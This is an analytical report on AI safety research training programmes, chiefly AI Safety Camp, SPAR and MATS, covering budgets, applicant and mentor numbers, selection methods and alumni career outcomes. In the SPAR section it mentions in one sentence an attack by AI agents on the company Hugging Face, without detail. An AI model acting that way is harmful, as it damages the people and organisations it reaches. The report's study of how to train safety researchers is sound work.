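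The camp published two example budgets before its tenth edition. A basic version, with two organisers and no stipends, would cost $58,000. A fuller version would cost $313,000 and pay stipends to 40 leads and 120 team members. The table shows how the cost per new researcher depends on how many participants enter the field because of the camp, assuming 160 participants in each version.

| People who enter because of the camp | Cost per person, basic version | Cost per person, fuller version |
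|---|---|---|
| 18 (11%, as if the camp caused every known position) | $3,200 | $17,400 |
| 8 (5%) | $7,300 | $39,100 |
| 2 (about 1%) | $29,000 | $156,500 |

At the fuller budget, 10 to 26 of the 160 participants would have to become researchers to match Arb's range. The camp's list of positions doesn't support a number as high as 26, although past editions may have cost less per person. Neither budget includes the participants' own time. At the minimum hours the camp has asked for, 40 leads and 120 team members together work 1,000 hours a week, equivalent to 25 full-time staff.

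The last row of the table is the least favorable to the camp, but it can't be ruled out, since many people who spend their evenings on a safety project would have found another way into the field. Alumni who have estimated the camp's effect on their own careers mostly describe a head start. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became the AI Standards Lab, guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. JJ Hepburn put the difference at 18 months or more. Lucius Bushnaq said a year or more, and thought it plausible that he would never have entered the field. All three were writing in support of a fundraiser, and people whose careers the camp didn't change had little reason to comment. If the 18 people in the first row each started a year sooner, the fuller camp would have produced 18 years of earlier work at a cost of $17,400 a year, and perhaps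 no additional researchers in the long run.

### Was the research any good?

A camp team can start a serious line of research. Bushnaq's project, for example, began at the sixth camp and continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The camp's teams have also produced papers on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal, and on making models harder to retrain for harmful purposes.

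Outside funding is one way to judge the typical project. The camp lists later grants worth about $1.4 million, which went to 11 of the roughly 100 teams in its first nine editions. Two teams received about two-thirds of the money. One of them, which received $305,000, studies whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, and its leader, Remmelt Ellen, is a camp organiser. The teams without grants were not all failures, because some good teams never applied and some funders dislike the camp's favoured subjects. Still, long-running projects like Bushnaq's seem to be the exception.

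The camp's organisers deliberately accept any project that meets a modest minimum standard instead of making projects compete. Chris Leong, a former participant and project lead who donated to the camp, wanted stricter selection. He argued that newcomers can't yet judge which directions are worth pursuing and could learn this from projects with a strong case behind them. Linda Linsefors, then an organiser, replied that the camp already required a sensible account of how each project would help. She thought that people would learn more on a mediocre project than on their own, and that they had too few other openings. Both may be right, because Leong was mostly concerned with research taste and Linsefors with people getting any experience at all.

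Some funders agreed with Leong. Oliver Habryka, a grant-maker who felt good about supporting the early camps, recommended against funding a later one because only a small fraction of its project leads excited him. He also objected to predicting later camps' results from those of past camps, because he thought the leads had become much worse. His objection is a serious problem for any estimate of cost per researcher based on alumni. People who attended in 2019 have had years to find jobs, but they may have worked with a different kind of lead than newcomers would now.

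A commenter on AI Safety Camp's appeal added that MATS had become more prestigious and probably attracted the stronger applicants. Possibly in response to the criticism, AI Safety Camp plans to examine the assumptions behind each research proposal more rigorously before accepting it for its twelfth edition. That will take more of the organisers' time, and the camp has struggled to pay even two of them.

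### SPAR's growth

SPAR began in spring 2023, when a student group at Berkeley recruited 12 researchers as supervisors, who chose 38 people from 96 applications. Supervisors had almost complete freedom, and the organisers spent little time on the projects once they were under way. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) reported that this saved the organisers time but made them less able to notice projects going off track.

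| Round | Applications | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 96 | about 12 | 38 |
| Spring 2025 | – | 46 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | – | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | 2,400 | 137 | – |
| Autumn 2026 | 6,000 | – | over 500 expected |

SPAR's projects tripled to 137 in the year after its spring 2025 round. SPAR reported that it had not lowered its bar for mentors between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, when projects increased by more than half. The economists' test of camels and hippos would predict this fast growth if supervision were scarce, because SPAR uses few mentor hours per newcomer. But MATS has grown too, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish the two programmes. SPAR's growth also shows that many researchers will supervise for a few hours a week if somebody else handles the administration. They may have been unwilling or unable to take on a full-time fellow.

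SPAR's applications also show the effect of publicity. They rose two and a half times in six months in 2026, and Kairos, which runs the programme, says many applicants cited recent events such as the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, or an attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Kairos thinks strong applications increased more slowly than the total. With a little over 500 places for 6,000 applicants, SPAR would accept about one in twelve and turn away most of the newly interested people.

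However, averages hide a poor match between applicants and mentors. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, barely more than the average team size. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Some of that difference probably reflects applicants' effort, but directing people to less famous mentors might fill places that would otherwise stay empty.

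There is little evidence about what participants do next. SPAR says that most projects lead to papers, some of which have appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and that some participants have received job offers. Kairos's count of alumni in safety jobs doesn't separate SPAR from its other programmes. The best-known independent dataset, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships but includes neither SPAR nor the camp.

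### Light and intensive supervision compared

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, compared it with SPAR in an online discussion. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS, which he pointed out is easier for a remote, part-time programme that pays no stipends. He said he would bet that the average research impact of SPAR participants was significantly lower than that of MATS participants. This is a guess about a programme he doesn't run, and he acknowledged that there might be many confounding factors. He suggested following the alumni of several programmes over time.

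He is probably right about the average, but that wouldn't show that intensive supervision is a better use of mentors. SPAR's participants may work only five hours a week, and many arrive with less experience, so they would probably achieve less even with the same mentor. SPAR also has three times as many people, so it would match MATS's total if its average were a third as high. And the average matters less if a few people do most of the important work. Kairos assumes this and focuses on roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants, about 30 people in a round the size of autumn 2025's. On that view, light supervision is partly a way to find people who deserve more of a senior researcher's time.

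Beginners clearly don't need much supervision to start. Hundreds of people a year now take on a project with an hour or two of guidance a week, or with a lead who is barely more experienced than they are. They do need someone to supply or refine a research question, which both programmes do before newcomers join.

Doing good work seems to require more supervision. In SPAR, the mentor chose the problem, so a published paper reflects the mentor's judgement as much as the participants'. Few camp teams, whose leads are less experienced, went on to attract grants. Kairos, which runs SPAR, also seems to think the program needs more oversight. It is hiring research managers to support newer mentors and plans to follow participants more closely. But when MATS asked its scholars in winter 2023–24 what they had found most valuable, only 38% chose mentorship, even though MATS is built around it. The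 rest may have valued the time, the money or each other's company more, although people are poor judges of which mistakes a mentor saved them from.

Supervision probably matters most when someone looks for a job. The employers MATS Research interviewed hired on trusted colleagues' recommendations, and employers who do so will probably give a second-year doctoral student's word less weight than a senior researcher's. SPAR has an advantage over the camp here, because its mentors come from organisations such as Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute and sometimes hire the people they supervised. Camp alumni have found another way around the problem, as two of them founded Apollo Research, where four others have also worked.

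## The MATS fellowship: applicants, places and mentors

Fellows at MATS do research full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS expects mentors to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, which is no more than some SPAR participants get, but it provides more support outside those meetings. Fellows get housing, meals and shared office space, and most meet weekly with a research manager who helps with plans and obstacles. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget.

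Applicants to MATS first choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. Those who pass this stage apply to streams, each of which is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The mentors rank their applicants, and MATS makes offers based on the rankings. Some mentors assign projects, while others let fellows propose them. In one large stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences.

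### Selection as a service to mentors

Mentors volunteer their time, and MATS designs its admissions around them. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd described choosing fellows as "something like a service to mentors". If a mentor would rather set a research task than read CVs, MATS will find contractors or build an automated process to mark the first round. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours investigating something and present what they find.

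In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS gave two reasons for putting mentors first. It thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Donors' enthusiasm, and so the number of fellows MATS could afford, also depended partly on who the mentors were. A third reason is implicit in its survey of that winter's mentors, 95% of whom said that an extra fellow would slow progress on their own projects. MATS therefore has to make mentoring worthwhile for people who have other important things to do.

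One drawback is that mentors may not want what the field needs. A mentor with a three-month project has good reason to prefer a fast programmer to someone who might choose better projects in five years. Kidd said that admissions put little weight on broad knowledge of AI safety, mostly because mentors don't necessarily ask for it, and that this might be a weakness. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* was harsher, claiming that by the end of a recent programme half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. That is one critic's impression, and MATS runs seminars to broaden fellows' knowledge.

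### More willing mentors than places

MATS's first full-scale programme, in summer 2022, had 7 mentors for 31 fellows. Since then, the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
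| Summer 2025 | – | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

From summer 2023 to summer 2026, applicants increased nearly fivefold and mentors nearly sevenfold, but places only doubled. If a shortage of mentors had limited the number of places, we would expect places to have grown about as fast as mentors.

The ratio of fellows to mentors exaggerates how much attention each fellow gets, because several mentors may share a project. The mentor count for winter 2023–24 is also uncertain, since MATS gives 20 in one place and names 23 in another. Fellows are unevenly spread across mentors, and Nanda alone has worked with about 60 over the years. A falling ratio could even be a sign that mentoring is scarce, if each mentor now has time for only one fellow while earlier mentors took four.

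Mentor applications make this last explanation unlikely. For winter 2024–25, MATS received 87 applications from prospective mentors, who together expected to take 223 fellows, or about 2.6 each. MATS planned for only 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS ended up with 57 mentors. If those 57 were willing to take as many fellows each as the previous winter's applicants, they had room for about 146, but MATS gave them 98.

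MATS turned away about half of the people who applied to be mentors for summer 2025, and someone who has never supervised anybody may misjudge how many fellows they can handle. Good mentors may therefore be rarer than willing ones. But MATS set its quality bar for mentors in winter 2024–25 partly according to how many fellows it wanted to accept, so failing to clear the bar doesn't show that someone would have been a bad mentor. The bar would presumably have been lower with 160 places.

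Money has limited places more directly. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who reviewed the summer 2023 programme for MATS, called mentors' time the main bottleneck, but also wrote that a funding shortage had capped the number of fellows and forced MATS to ration them among its mentors. Funding was again the limit the next winter, when the chosen mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could pay for. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour allowed MATS to accept about 18 more fellows, over a quarter of the cohort.

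Money is less clearly the limit now. The winter 2027 stipend is $19,200 for 12 weeks, which is $40 an hour again. If MATS had badly needed to stretch its budget, it would probably have kept the lower rate, since alumni surveyed in 2023 said they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average. That figure is probably too low for new applicants, because the alumni had accepted the job at $40 an hour and enjoyed it. MATS may now be competing with better-paid fellowships, or it may have richer donors.

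Each place also needs a desk, a bed and a share of a research manager's time. Research managers, like supervisors, are hard to hire because the job requires both research experience and skill with people. Kidd said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want such people more than any other kind. Some of the shortage of supervisors may therefore have shifted from mentors, who give an hour or two a week, to the research managers whose support makes that enough.

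Mentoring takes a modest amount of senior researchers' time. At one hour a week each, 120 fellows need 1,440 hours of meetings over 12 weeks, which is 36 weeks of full-time work for one person. If reading drafts, answering messages and choosing fellows triples that, the cohort takes about two years of a senior researcher's time and produces nearly 28 years of junior research. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much better the senior researchers are, but even a bad trade wouldn't show that mentors lack the time.

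The supply of would-be mentors at MATS is roughly keeping up with the number of people applying to be fellows. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that mentor applications grow by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8. In the podcast, Kidd gave lower figures, around 1.5 for mentors and between 1.4 and 1.7 for fellows.

### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS's executives used to choose the mentors themselves. They considered how much a person's research might reduce the danger from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the person would do without MATS. Since winter 2024–25, they have relied on outside advisers. That winter, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research non-profits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy institutes and grant-makers.

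Advisers mostly rated applicants in their own fields, and the median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it suspected its advisers shared certain biases. It then used the advisers' recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor should get. For returning mentors, it also considered the opinions of past fellows and research managers. By January 2026, the committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people.

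MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which its staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose the projects. This lets a small staff run a programme covering many kinds of research that they could not judge themselves. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't assess the chain from statistics about the advisers' employers, and asked for names. Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, compared the advisers to anonymous reviewers at an academic journal, who can be frank because nobody will hold a bad review against them. He is probably right that anonymity produces more honest ratings, but donors then have to trust that the raters are good without knowing who they are.

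A low rating often reflects doubts about the research rather than about the person's ability to supervise. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor than of those who worked on evaluations or on controlling untrustworthy systems. The programme had already decided that interpretability took up too much of an earlier cohort. Kidd also said that the committee has tended to rate governance researchers lower, even though many of its members are governance researchers themselves. A rejected mentor may therefore be able to train someone well, and any shortage is of mentors whose research the advisers think is worth doing.

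### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time instead of leaving it to each stream. MATS (2026) examined the results in 31 short, unsigned analyses. They use MATS's application records and mentors' private ratings and recommend changes for the autumn, so someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly wrote them. They also refer to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that an AI agent did much of the calculation. Some of the figures are inconsistent, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

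MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or otherwise considered further | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A language model did the first screening. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and most decisions about who advanced were based on those grades. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS marked down research experience that had little to do with the streams an applicant wanted to join. The page's summary says that about 600 people advanced to the mentors, but its table lists 804. The lower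 figure may refer only to the empirical track, for which the table lists 638.

Nearly two-thirds of applicants therefore never had a mentor look at their application. In summer 2022, by contrast, a third of all applicants got in.

Mentors ranked 63 people who received no offer, which is good evidence that most streams in 2026 did not lack suitable applicants. They had tested or read about these people and thought them worth listing, so there were about 50% more acceptable applicants than offers. Some may have been listed only in case others declined, and a mentor might not have wanted to take everyone on the list. Individual streams can still lack suitable applicants. In summer 2023, one mentor received no application that met their standards and took nobody, although 461 people had applied to the programme.

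### How well the scores predict mentors' choices

The analysis used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the score predicted mentors' rankings. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. It is 0.5 if the score predicts no better than chance and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

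MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that the score predicted which of the 1,683 applicants for empirical research were ranked by mentors, with an AUC of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because most applicants with low scores never reached a mentor and so could not be ranked. Among those who did reach mentors, the AUC was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.72. This means that in a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant from this group, the ranked applicant had the higher score about two times in three.

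A few hundred people with low scores reached the mentors anyway, perhaps because they had also applied to other tracks. The analysis's figures suggest that mentors ranked about 9% of the people they saw from the bottom three-fifths of empirical applicants, against 29% of those from the top fifth. If the lower rate also held for the roughly 750 low scorers no mentor saw, mentors would have ranked about 64 of them. The true number is probably smaller, since those who got through likely had something else in their favour. MATS could estimate it by sending mentors a random sample of low-scoring applications with the scores hidden.

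Mentors in different streams also look for different skills. Interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics, while control mentors gave more to software engineering and soft skills. A single score therefore can't assess applicants well for every stream, and an applicant rejected by mentors in one stream may suit another.

### How well applications predict performance

Being chosen by a mentor is only a proxy for doing good research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of fellows in the three cohorts before summer 2026 with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort (57 fellows), 34% in another (67 fellows) and 26% in the third (55 fellows). The page's summary gives the figure as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

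Even these figures overstate how well the applications predicted mentors' ratings. The last two cohorts' regressions used at least seven measures each, and seven random numbers would account for about a tenth of the variation among 67 people. The ratings are also imperfect, because mentors' scores for skill, execution, knowledge and motivation were so closely correlated that they mostly reflect one overall opinion.

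There is also an effect in the opposite direction, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who are more alike than the applicants were. Height helps in basketball, but it would predict little about performance within a professional team. MATS found that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. It recommended giving the test less weight. This may be good advice, but the result would look much the same if the test were useful for weeding out people who can't program. Fellows admitted with low scores presumably had other strengths, which would hide the test's value further.

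People who have met the candidates also find it hard to tell who will do well. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) describes an exercise in which an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now, after looking up what some of them had done since. On a 10-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too kind nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so roughly a third of people moved by more than that. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

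Most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8, so a change of 1.37 is large. The post doesn't give the correlation between the two sets of ratings, but it would be about 0.35 if each set had a standard deviation of 1.2. With a standard deviation of 1 it would be close to zero, and with 1.5 it would be nearly 0.6.

The researcher warned against taking the exercise too seriously, because they had guessed their first impressions years later. Knowing how people turned out probably made those guesses more accurate than the real impressions. On the other hand, a single meeting provides less information than a ten-hour research task. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, said in the same post that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long work trials. She usually wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to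 see than what they can already do.

### What twice as many applicants would buy

Publicity would bring MATS more applicants, and with a fixed number of places it could choose more strictly. A standard formula from personnel selection gives the benefit:

average gain = predictive correlation × selection intensity.

The predictive correlation is the correlation between the selectors' scores and the quality of people's later research. Selection intensity is how far the average successful applicant's score lies above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the top 120 of 2,200 applicants gives an intensity of about 2.0, and choosing the top 120 of 4,400 gives about 2.3. The difference before rounding is 0.28. MATS's regressions and the anonymous researcher's ratings are roughly compatible with a correlation of 0.3, though neither measures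 it directly. At 0.3, doubling the number of applicants would improve the average fellow's later research by 0.3 × 0.28, or about 0.08 standard deviations. At 0.5, the gain would be 0.14.

MATS expects a few exceptional people to do most of the good, so it would object that averages matter little. The table shows how many such people a cohort would contain on average if one applicant in 1,000 were exceptional and the other assumptions stayed the same.

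| Change | Applicants | Places | Correlation | Average fellow, compared with average applicant | Exceptional fellows per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 120 | 0.3 | +0.61 | 0.6 |
| Applicants doubled | 4,400 | 120 | 0.3 | +0.69 | 0.75 |
| Selection improved | 2,200 | 120 | 0.35 | +0.71 | 0.7 |
| Places doubled | 2,200 | 240 | 0.3 | +0.51 | 0.9 |

Doubling the applicants would bring in twice as many exceptional people, but MATS would reject more of them, because their scores wouldn't distinguish them well enough from other applicants. A slight improvement in selection would do about as much good as 2,200 more applications. Doubling the places would increase the number of exceptional fellows the most. It would also add 120 other fellows, who would on average be only about 0.2 standard deviations worse than the first 120. This fits Kidd's impression, written when MATS accepted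 about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

The case for publicity is stronger if exceptional people are easy to recognise. If selectors never missed an exceptional applicant, doubling the number of applicants would double the number of exceptional fellows, while doubling the number of places would add none. Kidd mentioned a few prodigies for whom MATS's main job was not to interfere, so some exceptional people may be easy to recognise. The two people who looked best in the anonymous researcher's exercise are evidence that not all of them are.

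The table also assumes that new applicants would be as good as the existing ones. When SPAR's applications surged in 2026, Kairos thought the number of strong applications grew more slowly than the rest. If the same happened at MATS, the gain from doubling the number of applicants would be even smaller. Publicity aimed at an unusual group, such as experienced mathematicians, could produce a larger gain than the table shows, particularly for a stream that has had to leave places empty.

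We can't confirm the calculation from past cohorts. The average rating mentors gave stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts while applications grew quickly. That would be expected if more applicants made little difference, but mentors may have raised their expectations, and we couldn't detect a gain of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in cohorts of this size.

Adding places would cost much more than attracting more applicants. At the rates MATS offers for winter 2027, stipends and computing for another 120 fellows would cost as much as $5.2 million per cohort, not counting housing, travel and staff. The burden of attracting more applicants would fall mostly on the applicants themselves. The general application takes one to two hours, so 2,200 more people would spend 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it, and nearly all of them would be rejected.

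## Where fellows go afterwards, and how much the programmes caused

Most people who finish a selective AI safety fellowship seem to stay in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni who had finished before winter 2023–24, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful.

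The 46% response rate implies that MATS surveyed about 157 alumni. Of those who responded, 56 (78%) were in alignment research. The share among all those surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did such work, to 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to respond, so 78% is probably too high for the whole group.

Searching public profiles can cover alumni who don't answer surveys. The independent dataset of nine fellowships covers 647 alumni, and its compiler estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work, and asked readers to treat it as a rough guide. The estimate makes it less likely that most of MATS's non-respondents had left the field, but a loose definition of safety work could inflate both this figure and MATS's own.

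The share of alumni that MATS reports as working directly in AI safety or security has fallen from 80% to 75%, but the two figures cover different groups. The 80%, from the announcement of its summer 2026 programme, covers alumni who graduated before 2025, while the 75% covers everyone who finished before 2026. By its own count, MATS had trained 446 fellows by the end of 2025, roughly 180 of them that year. If the older alumni stayed at 80%, just over two-thirds of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. Their share may be lower because they had had less time to find a job, or because there were fewer jobs for each of them. Older alumni may also have begun to leave the field. MATS could distinguish these explanations by publishing the share for each cohort.

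| Count | People covered | Share working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78%, including 29% independently |
| Follow-up of MATS's 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time, 22% partly |
| MATS, graduates before 2025 | not stated | 80% |
| MATS, graduates before 2026 | not stated | 75% |
| Nine fellowships, public profiles | 647 | about 80% |

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. More seriously, the cohort figures in the published table put 101 of 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. At least 81 people would have to belong in both columns, so we can't use the table to determine where alumni work. The publication figures are more plausible. Among respondents from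 the fourth to sixth cohorts, 79% had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the eighth, who had barely finished.

Adding up different programmes' successes would count some careers twice, because 21.5% of the alumni in the nine-fellowship dataset had done at least one other fellowship. Twenty percent of alumni from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% from MATS. One reader of the dataset saw nothing wrong with people doing more than one, since some need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers rather than three.

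### Losses after the fellowship

Some of the clearest evidence of attrition comes from the 36 fellows who stayed for MATS's four-month extension in 2024. To stay, they had needed their mentors' endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Eleven worked full-time on safety, but three had found no paid position of any kind. With so few answers, the true unemployment rate could have been from 4% to 41%. Almost all the fellows who answered an earlier survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so, though one person joined a lab in a technical job unrelated to safety.

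MATS treated the unemployment as a partial failure of its career support, but also noted that there were fewer safety posts than interested researchers. Better career advice would help individuals compete for those posts, but it would increase the number of filled posts only if some were empty because suitable people hadn't applied.

Six of the 18 were independent researchers, who usually live on grants. The fellows who considered this path worried about how long the money would last. Independent researchers count as successes in a survey while their grants run, so the 29% in the 2024 survey may include people with a few months of income left. MATS hasn't published how many of them later won another grant or found a job.

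Burnout is harder to trace, because nobody has published how many researchers leave the field for this reason. In a recent survey of about 80 people who worked on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But the respondents chose to take part in a survey about such problems, and those who had considered leaving may not have left. An organiser who spent the summer of 2026 among AI safety workers in Berkeley described someone who arrived well connected in the field and fairly sure of changing careers to work in it, but burned out quickly and turned back towards a more conventional path. She suspected that long hours were only part of the reason, because people who lived and ate with colleagues could never get away from the subject.

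There are no usable figures on departures from company safety teams either. A fellow who joins such a team and moves to product work a year later may keep the same employer on their public profile, so someone compiling alumni outcomes could easily keep counting them as a safety researcher. Measuring these departures would require asking the same alumni every year what they work on, including those who have stopped answering.

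### Fellows who work on capabilities

The 1.4% figure for capabilities work was originally 7%, or five people. Kidd explained that two of the five had not finished the programme in the period covered and two more had answered too late for the published analysis. Including the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd thought this would be misleading, because the analysis also left out other alumni who had answered late.

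The nine-fellowship dataset gives a similar estimate by another method, with 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, working at frontier labs outside the safety teams. According to a later comment based on MATS's career records, eight alumni worked in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If 80% of alumni were in safety, 10% would be in capabilities. These counts use different definitions, and people on a lab's safety team sometimes described their work as both safety and capabilities.

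MATS argued in 2023 that losing some fellows to capabilities work is acceptable. It guessed that one additional typical fellow working on safety did as much good as 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers did harm, because safety had more easy discoveries left and much capabilities work was irrelevant to dangerous AI. If the lower figure is right, a programme does more good than harm as long as fewer than five-sixths of its fellows go into capabilities. Even the 10% estimate is far below that, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess.

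The guess compares typical researchers, but fellows selected by MATS may be much better than typical. If a fellow who moved to capabilities work advanced it as much as 20 ordinary researchers would, that loss would offset the work of two to four safety researchers. With eight safety researchers for every such loss, MATS would still help safety more than it hurt it, but by a much smaller margin.

Another version of the argument compares the sizes of the two fields. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 to each would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The ratio is the right measure if dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work and safety research is cumulative. The extra capabilities researchers would shorten the available time by about 5%, but the safety field would do 50% more work per year, so it would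 get about 43% more done before dangerous AI arrived.

But some research takes years however many people join in, because each step depends on the previous one. Garrett Baker made this point in reply to another of Kidd's calculations about the field's growth. Extra safety researchers can't make up for lost time on such problems. Other critics object to dividing work into safety and capabilities, since better-behaved models are also easier to sell. They think work on today's models may contribute nothing to controlling far more intelligent systems, so they would count many successful fellows as losses.

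MATS also doubted that it had caused many of the losses, because its typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics and would probably have worked in AI anyway. This is reasonable, but the same doubt applies to the successes, because at least some fellows expected to do safety research even without MATS. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have done that winter, allowing several answers, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment.

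### Two conditions for adding a researcher

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes, including MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot. None had published a comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants, or announced before a cohort began which outcomes it would count. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost per outcome. LASR Labs, a London research programme, claimed in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support the figure.

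The audit covered only what the programmes had made public. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit prompted ML4Good to release an assessment it had used for a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

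According to the audit, a placement adds a researcher only if the fellow would not otherwise have reached the job and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Suppose 100 fellows get jobs, and 60 of them would have stayed out of the field without the programme. If employers would have filled 45 of those 60 posts with equally good people anyway, the programme has added 15 researchers.

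In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but the combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably". According to the audit, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such motivated people would probably have found another way into the field. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone willing to work unpaid for ten weeks may still fail to find a mentor or, later, an employer.

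Whether someone equally good would have filled a fellow's post depends on what limits the field. If posts are scarce and many applicants could do the work, a fellowship mostly changes who gets hired. If employers leave posts empty because no applicant can work independently, a programme that teaches people to do so adds researchers. Fellows who start organisations or win grants don't take an existing post, though they may use money that would have funded someone else.

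In MATS's table of the benefits that alumni reported in 2025, greater research or technical skill comes first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). In the accompanying text, MATS claims that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni named skill less often. That is wrong if each answer is counted separately, but the three answers about contacts and credentials add up to 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. The distinction matters because a new skill may let someone do a job that would otherwise stay empty, whereas a better résumé often just puts them ahead of another applicant.

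Credentials still have some value to the field. An employer who trusts a fellowship's selection spends less time assessing unfamiliar applicants, which is often done by senior researchers. This could let an organisation hire sooner or take a chance on someone it would otherwise have rejected.

Only employers can say what they would have done without a particular candidate. The audit found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to asking them. 80,000 Hours reported that employers weren't otherwise considering 15 of the people it had suggested. In the discussion, the auditor suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answers would be guesses, but much better informed than an alumnus's view of the competition.

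### Comparing fellows with near misses

To find out whether fellows would have entered the field anyway, the audit recommended a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone with at least 70 points. Applicants who score 71 have almost the same prospects as those who score 69, and differ mainly in having been admitted. Researchers plot a later outcome, such as full-time work in AI safety after 18 months, against the application score. If the programme has no effect, the outcome should rise smoothly with the score. The size of a sudden jump at 70 points is an estimate of the programme's effect.

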